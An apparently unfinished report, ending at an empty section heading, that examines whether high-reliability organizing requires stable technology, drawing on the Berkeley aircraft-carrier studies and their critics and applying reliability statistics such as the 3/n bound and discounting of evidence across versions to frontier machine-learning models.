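# Does High-Reliability Organizing Require Stable Technology? The Case of Frontier Machine Learning

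## What high-reliability research found about stable technology

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs a hazardous technology at high capacity for long periods with almost no serious failures. The standard examples are air traffic control, electricity grids and aircraft carrier flight decks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study such organizations in the mid-1980s, and managers in many other industries have since tried to copy what they described. High-reliability organizing refers to the practices and habits of attention that an organization uses to pursue this level of reliability, whether or not it has reached it yet.

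The Berkeley group also observed that people in the organizations it studied understood their technology very well, and that the technology changed slowly. The strongest interpretation of this observation, which this report calls the stability condition, is that high-reliability organizing requires technology that is well understood, changes slowly, and is run by settled procedures. If that is true, the developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available) cannot borrow the methods of the aircraft carriers and control rooms, because they replace their main product every few months.

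### Perrow's claim and the Berkeley reply

The research started as a reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or foresaw, and tight coupling means that there is so little slack between the parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone has time to work out what is happening. Perrow called these large accidents "normal" because the potential for them lies in the design. At Three Mile Island, a minor local fault, together with the operators' mistaken picture of the state of the plant, quickly grew into a crisis.

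On this view, neither good management nor the engineer's usual remedy of adding backups gets rid of the problem. Every backup is one more part that can interact with the others, and it tempts people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed. The failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too.

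The founders of the Berkeley project were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps attack pilot, Karlene Roberts, who studied organizational behavior, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training. According to Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), La Porte and Perrow had both served on the commission that President Carter convened after Three Mile Island. The group agreed that, according to the existing literature, organizations running hazardous technology were unlikely to avoid serious failures. They were struck that a few seemed to be doing much better than predicted, and that hardly anyone had studied how. Most research on hazardous technology started from accidents, whereas the Berkeley researchers proposed to observe routine operations.

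The researchers picked three organizations: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system; the electric operations and power generation departments of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility; and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. Bourrier says the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was added later, but Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, counts it among the original three. For about three years, a small team went to sea for five to ten days at a time, with one member on the deck, another on the bridge and a third in the tower. Roberts recalls that questionnaires were of little use because nobody yet knew enough about these organizations to ask the right questions.

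The group chose its sites because they were already succeeding. According to Bourrier, the researchers decided in advance that these organizations had the properties of interest, and they never meant to draw a sample and test it. They never counted NASA as an HRO. Rochlin later set out criteria for membership, which Roberts reprints. Among them are that the public demands both safety and high output, that the organization cannot easily trade one for the other, and that it avoids learning its main task by trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". Rochlin disliked the HRO label, though, because it suggested a fixed standard that an organization either meets or fails. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking".

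### What the record looked like

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that a typical aircraft carrier deployment of six to eight months involves eight to ten thousand arrested landings, in which a hook on the aircraft catches a cable stretched across the deck. Crew members must adjust four engines below deck to the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft. If they set the engines for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they set them for one that is too light, the aircraft may roll off the end of the deck into the sea. On a busy day the crew makes six hundred to a thousand of these settings.

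The Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard. That amounts to about a million individual settings over the ship's life, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced deck officers and chiefs guessed that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used that guess to estimate a rate of roughly one in a million, about the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight. The estimate is less certain than it looks because it relies on memory. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that somebody caught in time, so nobody can say how close to failure the system usually ran.

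Air traffic control achieved its safety record differently from aircraft carriers. Carriers work close to the limit of what their equipment and people can do, whereas controllers stay well within it by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Leveson and colleagues use this difference to object to the whole debate. They argue that engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled. The airspace is divided into sectors that barely interact, and aircraft are kept far enough apart that one controller's mistake leaves time for a correction. If so, its good record does not count against Perrow, whose argument was about tightly coupled systems. But they also criticize Perrow, because his chart places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems and much of manufacturing among the least, which does not match historical accident rates.

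They also object that the HRO literature tends to treat reliability and safety as the same property. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and a system can have either without the other. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every component worked as specified. The legs produced a normal burst of noise as they unfolded, and the software shut off the engines too early because its designers had been told that such signals meant touchdown. Treating the two properties as one does little harm for a flight deck in peacetime, where landing aircraft safely is nearly the whole job. The difference can be large in an organization with other goals.

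### A well-understood technical core

La Porte and Paula Consolini give the fullest statement about technology in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). In a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote and criticize, they write that HROs make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". People in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and fear that this knowledge will lull them. The paper adds that the drive for predictability has produced "relatively stable technical processes" that each organization has come to understand well.

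On the carriers, much of this understanding is written down in manuals. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's flight procedures a "book of historical errors" because they forbid actions that have ended badly before. The Navy also has standard operating procedures, which are written and tested sequences of steps that staff learn to follow for a known task. But Rochlin and colleagues stress that the manuals cover single tasks in great detail with little on how to fit them together, and that probably no one in the Navy knows every task involved in running a flight deck. The rest is operating knowledge, meaning what an organization has learned from running a system about how it behaves, how it fails and what to do when it fails. Long-serving chief petty officers carry a large part of it from ship to ship. So only the organization as a whole can have "nearly full knowledge", and that knowledge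 is more of the equipment than of the whole operation.

Crews do learn by trial and error, but within limits. The crew of a carrier just out of the shipyard has to experiment to learn how to park aircraft on its particular deck, where a bad arrangement can block all movement. It spends weeks handling single aircraft before it moves on to more crowded decks, and then to the pace it will need on deployment. Early in that sequence, a mistake delays the crew by an afternoon. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers judged the risk to people and equipment visibly higher.

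Authority changes with the situation too. La Porte and Consolini distinguish three modes. In routine operation, the formal hierarchy governs and people follow procedure. When the tempo rises, the organization becomes flatter, and decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In an emergency, people take up roles they have rehearsed for that kind of emergency. Most writers repeat the example of the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck, who may halt flight operations and has a duty to do so on seeing danger. Leveson and colleagues point out that this power is narrow, because the sailor can only stop a landing, and aborting a landing is almost always safe on an open sea with little traffic. At a crowded airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off.

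In 1999 Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley group early, and his co-authors Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five principles from this body of work. These have since become the usual summary of what an HRO does:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small errors and near misses as evidence about the health of the whole system, and they distrust long quiet periods.
- Reluctance to simplify: they hold on to awkward details and competing explanations, because a tidy account of a problem leaves something out.
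- Sensitivity to operations: managers stay close to the actual work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) offers Boeing as the counter-example, with a headquarters in Chicago, far from the engineers and factories around Seattle.
- Commitment to resilience: the organization prepares to contain trouble and keep working after something has gone wrong, as well as to prevent it.
- Deference to expertise: in a crisis the decision goes to the person who knows most, which may be someone junior.

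None of the five mentions stable technology. They describe how people pay attention, so they can be read as advice for any organization. Readers have largely taken them that way and have mostly overlooked La Porte and Consolini's remark about well-understood technical processes.

### Three readings of the finding

The finding describes the sites reasonably well, provided that one specifies what was stable. The people on the carriers were not, since nearly the entire crew turned over every forty months or so, and half the officers every year. Rochlin and colleagues called flight operations the "least stable environment" of the three they were examining, and recalled that after 1946 crews had to learn to use jet aircraft and the angled flight deck at sea, with no book to learn from. Leveson and colleagues find only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of the same history, most of them introduced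 slowly. These accounts are compatible, because carriers changed much more than air traffic control, where equipment hardly ever changed, but more slowly than most commercial industry. The researchers also studied these systems only after they had matured. Roberts says that all of the organizations had taken many years to reach the performance the group observed, and that the group knew little of their past. In the 1930s, air traffic control relied on maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and the people on the ground had no direct radio link to the aircraft.

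A stronger claim is that stability helped produce the good record. Leveson and colleagues agree that stable processes gave the organizations a chance to learn from operating experience, and that technical stability has improved accident rates. But they also report that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years because attempts to introduce new technology safely had failed, leaving the system close to gridlock. A company that competes on innovation could not accept that. There is also some evidence that stability can reduce reliability. Rochlin and colleagues, drawing on Weick, call the combination of stability, routine and lack of challenge one of the great threats to reliability because it leads to complacency, and they credit the constant arrival of new people with keeping old procedures under scrutiny. Their concern is unchanging work more than unchanging technology,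 so it doesn't cancel the benefit of stable technology, but it does mean that more stability is not always better.

In its strict form, the stability condition makes stable technology a requirement for high-reliability organizing. The Berkeley fieldwork cannot establish this. Every organization in the study was a success, and by the researchers' own description every one ran relatively stable technology. The study included no organization that had stable technology and failed, and none that tried the same practices on rapidly changing technology. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects its cases by their outcome. Even critics such as Leveson and colleagues make a weaker claim, concluding that the practices may not apply to organizations with more uncertainty and faster change, or may be much harder to carry out there. A single organization that stayed highly reliable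 through fast technical change would refute the strict condition.

La Porte and Consolini present stable processes as the outcome of a drive for predictability. These organizations might therefore have partly created their own stability, though scholars disagree about how much.

### How a frontier model is made and run

In machine learning, the technology that would have to be stable is the model. A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Engineers write the program but not the numbers, which training produces.

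In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, computer code and often images. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts all the parameters very slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across all the data, typically for weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The resulting network can plausibly continue almost any text, and it gains a great deal of knowledge and skill along with that ability, but it does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

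Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model behaves. The developer usually trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A developer can run new post-training on the same pre-trained model to get a product that behaves differently, without repeating the expensive pre-training.

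Before release, the developer's staff and often outsiders test the model. They give it problems with known answers, try to provoke harmful output, and check for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. The results depend partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and software used to bring out what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

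Most developers then run the model on their own servers and sell access through a chat application or an API that other companies' software can use. Some instead publish the parameters, which they cannot later recall. A model on the developer's own servers normally runs with standing instructions that accompany every conversation, filters that block certain requests and answers, and systems that monitor for misuse. The developer can change any of these overnight without changing the parameters.

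The same model can also serve as an agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. Suppose a user asks it to fix a bug in a program. The model produces a command to open a file, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then produces another command, perhaps to change the code, and then one to run the tests. This cycle can continue for hundreds of steps. The damage a wrong step can do depends on both the model and the permissions the surrounding software gives it, which can range from one folder on one machine to a company's whole network and the open internet.

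## How stable technology makes reliable operation possible

La Porte and Consolini observed stable technical processes in the organizations they studied, but this observation does not explain what the stability did for them. It could have helped in at least four ways. People who know what causes what can write procedures in advance. Staff who repeat the same task learn it well and notice when something is wrong. An organization that knows the limits of its equipment knows when to stop. And while the system stays the same, a long run without failures is evidence about how it will behave in the future. Changing the technology weakens all four, though not equally, and one can roughly estimate how much it weakens the evidence from a run without failures.

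### Procedures written in advance

A procedure depends on a prediction about how equipment will behave. On an aircraft carrier, for example, planners work out from theory or past accidents that a heavier aircraft puts a larger load on the arresting cable, and that a certain setting on the arresting engine will absorb it. They trace the causes and effects to find where a person can intervene, and write down what that person should do. Crews then test the steps on real equipment and correct them. A new sailor can then act correctly within seconds without repeating the reasoning.

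According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), engineers in older fields can trust a design before it has an operating record because they use tested methods based on well-understood theory, keep the design simple, and depart as little as possible from designs they already trust. Software offers less of this support. Its failures come from design mistakes, and a tiny difference in the input can produce a completely different output. An engineer who has seen a cable hold ten tons and twenty can be fairly confident that it will hold fifteen, but a programmer cannot assume that a program will handle the input 15 because it handled 10 and 20.

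When the technology changes, the reasons a procedure's steps worked may no longer hold, and reading the procedure won't reveal this. Someone has to go back to the original reasoning and find every step that depended on the altered part. This may be quick if the planners understand why the steps worked. A heavier aircraft, for example, needs only a new table of settings. If the planners knew only from experience that the steps worked, they have to gather that experience again. Understanding the equipment therefore matters more here than its age, and an organization with a good theory of its equipment could keep its procedures current through fairly rapid change. Littlewood and Strigini are less hopeful about software, where even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it might do.

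### Practice and the sense of what is normal

Through repetition, staff learn to carry out the steps without looking them up and learn how the equipment looks and sounds when it is working properly. An operator who has watched a needle waver many times knows that the wavering is normal and notices when it stops. The organization can then investigate before an accident.

Rochlin and colleagues report that the electricity utilities and air traffic control emphasized long training, careful selection, stable teams and tasks, and accumulated experience. The Navy's carriers, with their constant turnover, had much less of this and had to rebuild their working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. The researchers took this as a challenge to existing theory. One plausible explanation is that stable equipment and tasks can partly substitute for stable staff, because newcomers can learn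 something fixed from a core of chiefs who already know it. That would make the carriers a poor precedent for an organization in which both the staff and the equipment are new.

After a change, people may treat harmless new behavior as a fault and raise false alarms, or they may dismiss a real fault as one more novelty. Dismissing faults is probably more dangerous, because after a few weeks of surprises, surprise stops being a useful warning. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of replacing an alarm system. How much an alarm adds to safety depends on its false alarms, its missed alarms, its display and the training of the people who respond to it, so an assessor can easily judge a new alarm system only if it behaves almost exactly like the old one. A more accurate alarm could still make a plant less safe if operators misread it.

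After equipment is modified, staff relearn a task faster if they do it often. A deck crew that makes as many as a thousand engine settings on a busy day can relearn the routine fairly soon. People who handle a certain emergency once a decade need a simulator that matches the new equipment to relearn their response that quickly.

### Knowing when to stop

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which people have studied a system and know it behaves acceptably. To use one, staff need something they can measure, a limit set well short of where trouble begins, and an action that puts the system into a safe state, where it can remain without doing harm. The controllers' five miles between aircraft is one such limit. In a nuclear plant, a protection system shuts down the reactor when a temperature reaches its threshold. A known envelope is especially useful when time is short because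 nobody needs to diagnose the problem before acting.

Engineers usually create the margin by building something stronger than normal use requires. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this works only if the system responds smoothly to an identifiable stress, such as weight or heat, and software normally has neither a smooth response nor such a stress. The load on a computer's operating system comes closest, but they found that its effect on failures was not clearly understood. They regard "stress testing" of software as a way to find bugs, not to measure dependability.

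A software system's envelope therefore has to describe the circumstances in which it operates. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes an envelope for self-driving cars that covers weather, light, traffic and road layout, and includes how often each condition occurs. Developers can also shrink the envelope until they understand it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) contrasts a car that must drive anywhere with a driverless metro train or a self-moving crane in a factory. The train and the crane may have equally strict safety requirements, but they are much easier to assess because their surroundings are simple and protected.

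After a change, the old limits may be too loose or too strict, and nobody knows which until someone tests them again. The change can also leave the system without a safe state. Stopping a model that only drafts text is harmless, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database could leave the records in worse condition than if it had finished or never started.

### A clean record as evidence

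Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without failing, and each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of such a run is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without such a complication has shown only that the risk is probably below 6%.

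The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such cautious limits as estimates in further calculations can lead to bad decisions.

Crews on the Enterprise made roughly one million engine settings with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong one, which gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate of such losses. But the four settings for one landing involve the same crew and aircraft at the same time, so they are hardly independent. Counting the 250,000 landings instead gives a bound of 12 in a million. Neither figure establishes the rate of one in a million that Rochlin and colleagues estimated for the fleet, which would take three million settings without a loss. A single deployment of eight to ten thousand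 landings supports a bound of only 3 or 4 in 10,000. The ship's full record gives a much lower bound because it pools many deployments, which is legitimate only to the extent that the aircraft, the arresting gear and the procedures stayed alike.

It would take three million consecutive flights without a mid-air collision to show, from that record alone, that such collisions are as rare as one in a million flights. The airlines of a large country can complete that many flights within a year. Because air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years, an analyst could have pooled many times that number.

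### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some reliability requirements are so strict that even a perfectly stable system's operating record cannot show that they are met. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion flight hours without such a failure.

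They also give a Bayesian version of the argument. Bayesian statistics begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and revises it as data arrive. If an observer starts with essentially no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand and much worse odds on the next million. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe that the system is that reliable before the test begins.

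Butler and Finelli reached the same result at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait drops to 16 days. But such systems usually need more computing for each input, and someone must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. The calculation also assumes a constant probability of failure. If the probability changes during the mission, the system needs even more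 testing.

When faults are fixed as they appear, testing time grows faster than reliability, because testing finds the common faults first and leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

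The remaining confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's success with similar products, but that success helps less than one might expect. If a development method has worked in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it works next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten projects, the estimated chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve. This estimate also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. A well-tested theory and a family of similar products, the usual substitutes for a long record, therefore both take considerable stability to build up as well.

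Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western civil aviation authorities accept evidence of good engineering practice and require no statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear guidelines of their time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate layers of protection to achieve a lower probability. More recent work has not overturned the basic result. *CUBICS* (2026), on machine-learning components, still calls it infeasible to prove by mileage alone that catastrophic failures are rare.

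### When each version replaces the last

The calculations so far treat the system as fixed. Suppose instead that a developer regularly replaces its model, that each version gets n failure-free trials, and that a share w of all the evidence gathered so far (the carry-over) still applies to the next version. The first version has n trials of evidence, the second has n + wn, and the third has n + wn + w²n. If w is below 1, this sum approaches n/(1−w), and the bound on the failure rate settles at about 3(1−w)/n.

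The following figures are an illustration, with 10,000 agent runs per version and invented values of w.

| Carry-over (w) | Effective trials in the long run | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | no limit | keeps falling |

A developer that starts afresh with each version is like a carrier that may count only its latest deployment. If the carry-over, w, is anything below 1, the record eventually stops improving, however many clean versions follow. At w = 0.9, the record takes 22 versions to reach nine-tenths of its final value, or several years at a few months per version.

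A particular target does not require perfect stability. To support a rate of one in a million, the developer in the example could either have a carry-over of about 0.997 or discard all its old evidence and run three million trials on each version. So for this mechanism, more testing can make up for less stability, at least while trials are easy to run and the target is not extreme.

The formula has a counterpart in Bayesian statistics. In the version Littlewood and Strigini use, prior knowledge counts as hours of operation already observed, and the real hours are added to them. Carry-over multiplies the accumulated hours by w whenever a new version arrives. Statisticians call this kind of discounted prior a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. When there have been no failures, (1−p)ⁿ becomes (1−p)ʷⁿ, so each old trial counts as a fraction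 w of a new one, but the mathematics does not show how to choose w.

### How much old evidence is worth

It is difficult to choose a comparable past system. Littlewood and Strigini found no measure of how similar two programs, or two development processes, are. They ask whether building an automatic landing system resembles building electronic flight controls, and how closely. They see some promise in improving a product in small steps and keeping each version in service long enough to build a convincing record, but this requires the parts to interact in simple, well-understood ways. In some large programs, repairs eventually became as likely to make things worse as to make them better.

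Simply discounting old evidence also overlooks the possibility that the new version is much worse, in which case the evidence may be misleading as well as less informative. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine an old system whose failure probability is known and a replacement that the assessor believes, with confidence c, to be no worse. If the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and c is 90%, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new one before any testing is about 10%, almost all of it due to the assessor's doubt rather than the old system's failure rate.

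That result is extreme because it supposes that a worse system might fail every time. In a milder hypothetical example from Strigini (2025), 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, while the other 10% have one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, ten thousand times the certified figure. This doubt fades with use, since by the 3/n rule about 300 flights without an accident make a rate of one in a hundred implausible. A short record is therefore enough to detect a badly flawed new version, though not to prove that a version is very good.

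Littlewood and colleagues also find that using the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when everyone is certain that the new one is better. Tests quickly expose a system that fails often, but an improved system may fail just rarely enough to pass them. A clean test result is therefore less reassuring for the new system than it would have been for the old one.

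Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much old evidence counts under new conditions, using a worked example with assumed inputs. The car and its software stay the same, and only the season changes, from autumn and winter to spring and summer in one city. Difficult driving situations make up 9% of the summer total against 14% in winter, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, an exchange rate of 0.12. At w = 0.12, the long-run bound in the illustration would improve only from 3 to about 2.6 in 10,000. The benefit of more winter driving also levels off, so a constant w probably overstates the value of a very long record. Different assumptions would give a different exchange rate, but the example is still sobering because a new frontier model would seem to be a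 bigger change than a new season. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

### Counting trials instead of years

The bound depends on the number of trials, not on how long they take. If a service has a billion weekly users and each runs the model once, a week without a failure gives a bound of 3 in a billion. Ten hours of use per person would add up to the ten billion hours that Butler and Finelli thought out of reach. A version in service for only three months could therefore collect more trials than an aircraft carrier does in its whole life, and on this measure stability is better counted in exposures than in years.

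Developers of self-driving cars already reason partly in this way. To show with 95% confidence that their cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, they would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. Bishop and colleagues propose starting with a small fleet and letting it grow only as it accumulates miles without a mishap. They calculate how much further the cars can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, and convert that distance into months. A growing fleet covers the distance sooner, so the same evidence justifies fewer months of driving.

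That conversion exposes a limit to the argument from scale, because extra users increase the evidence and the occasions for failure in the same proportion. Under Littlewood and Strigini's result, a week without failures justifies even odds that the next week will also have none, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. If single failures do modest damage, the relevant measure is the failure rate per run, and a large service can quickly establish that it is low. If one failure would be a catastrophe, the relevant measure is the time until the first one. Calendar time still matters in that case, because three months without failures are, on their own, weak evidence about the next three years.

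The trials are also far from independent. Many users give a model nearly the same task, and every copy shares the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. If a billion runs fell into groups of a thousand that always succeed or fail together, they would count as only a million independent trials, and the bound would rise from 3 in a billion to 3 in a million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and still obtain a cautious bound. However, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a growing run of successes makes it more likely either that the software has no faults or that its trials are perfectly correlated, without showing which is true.

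Failures may also go unnoticed. The loss of an aircraft is hard to miss, but a user who receives a subtly wrong answer may never find out, let alone report it. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, the true bound on the failure rate is ten times the calculated one. If nobody would notice a type of failure, a clean record is no evidence that it is rare.

Finally, the trials have to resemble the use that people want to predict. Running more trials helps with conditions that are merely rare. If a dangerous situation arises once in ten million runs, 10,000 test runs will almost certainly miss it, while a billion real runs will include it about a hundred times. But large numbers don't help with conditions that have never come up, such as a new set of permissions or an attacker who deliberately searches for an input that makes the model fail. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the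 same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference from tests. Similarly, a model's record can stop being a good guide to its behavior when people begin to use it differently, even if its parameters have not changed. For example, a billion ordinary conversations are poor evidence of how it would behave with control of a power grid.

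## Whether stability is a condition of reliability or a result of it

The organizations in the Berkeley study may have become reliable because their technology happened to change slowly enough for them to learn it. They may also have worked to keep it stable, or ended up with old equipment because they rejected every replacement they could not trust. If stability comes with the industry, an organization with less stable technology can do little about it, but if others achieved stability by effort, their methods might be worth copying.

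### The objection that the sites were special

The researchers chose sites that were already succeeding, so their study cannot show that the practices caused the success. Leveson and colleagues add that the practices were workable there because of the sites' unusual features: little technical uncertainty, slow change, and few conflicts between safety and other goals. Competitive industries that depend on innovation usually lack all three.

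Redundancy is one practice that might depend on mature technology. During carrier landings, as many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as the crew calls out the arresting-engine settings, so somebody is likely to catch a slip. Leveson and colleagues argue that such backups protect against random failures by single parts or people, but not against errors in the design of the system. If the table of settings is wrong, all the listeners will confirm the wrong number. People have had years to find the design errors in a mature technology, and much of what still goes wrong may well be slips that listeners can catch. A new technology still has many of its design errors, so the same redundancy probably adds less safety.

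The critics have a similar doubt about leaving decisions to front-line operators. Operators who ignored a procedure have sometimes prevented an accident, but they have also often caused losses, and usually nobody can tell the two cases apart until afterwards. To decide well, an operator needs either information about the whole system or a simple action that is nearly always safe. Both are easier to find in a system that people already know well.

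Agreement about goals, however, has nothing to do with technology. In peacetime a carrier can easily postpone flights in bad weather, because it flies mainly to train and stay ready. Most organizations have a mission other than safety and feel pressure to put it first. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, for instance, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the International Space Station. The critique is therefore weaker as an argument for the stability condition in particular, because innovative companies differ from the Berkeley sites in their goals as well as their technology. If they fail to become highly reliable, commercial pressure might be the reason.

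The critics' distinction between reliability and safety also affects what stability can be expected to achieve. Leveson and colleagues note that reactors of the Chernobyl design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures, but the disaster still happened. Long practice with unchanging equipment mainly helps people and parts meet their specifications, which makes the system safer only if the specifications are right. Conversely, the Navy could reduce accidents by slowing its landings, waiting for perfect weather or letting only its most experienced pilots land, but it would then fail to train its crews for combat. An organization that cared only about safety could stop after any change in its technology until it understood the new equipment, but an HRO has to keep operating while it learns, which makes changing technology harder to cope with.

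Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also question how good the carriers' record was. Roberts had proposed counting how often an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count reached tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organization still in business would pass, since one can imagine a failure at every second of a hazardous activity. They prefer to compare accident rates, and say that carrier landings have a relatively high one. Rochlin and colleagues' estimate of one serious error in a million covers only wrong engine settings. The Enterprise, the ship on which those settings were made, also ran aground off San Diego. Dulac and colleagues count this among the effects of combat, but Rochlin and colleagues link it to a difficult exercise that combined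 two usually held separately. The carriers are therefore better evidence about particular tasks than about the safety of a whole ship.

### One altered word

Part of the critique relies on a passage from La Porte and Consolini that both critical papers print as one quotation. As quoted, La Porte and Consolini seem to move directly from nearly full technical knowledge to a "drive for technical predictability" that has resulted in stable processes. But Leveson and colleagues joined separate passages with ellipses, and the original phrase, on page 30, is "drive for operational predictability". The altered word may be only a copying error that ended up in both papers.

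A drive for technical predictability would be a wish to know how the equipment will behave. A drive for operational predictability is a wish for the whole operation to go as planned, with the aircraft landed or the electricity delivered, and settling the technical processes is one way to achieve that. The original wording therefore implies that the organizations stabilized their processes to deliver the results they had to. In the altered version, too, the drive comes first and stability follows from it. But Leveson and colleagues treat stable processes mainly as a property of the sites, and Dulac and colleagues go further and describe complete technical knowledge as something HROs require.

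The sites had less certainty than the critics ascribe to them, though probably far more than the first users of a new technology have. La Porte and Consolini claimed only that the sites had "nearly full" knowledge. The Navy's attempt to install a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson gives some idea of how far that was from full knowledge. ZOG could work as intended only if somebody knew and entered almost every detail of the ship's operations, which Rochlin and colleagues describe as close to impossible without a special effort. Schulman (2021), a political scientist who has studied HROs for decades, recounts how a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant warned supervisors not to let their crews believe that the planners had thought of everything.

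The original wording only partly answers the objection about the choice of sites. It weakens the idea that the sites were simply lucky in their technology, but an organization could have pursued predictability just as hard, failed, suffered accidents, and so never entered the study. The sentence is also an interpretation by observers who, as Roberts admits, knew little of the sites' past. Finding out whether these organizations produced their own stability requires looking at what they did when somebody proposed a change.

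### How organizations make their own stability

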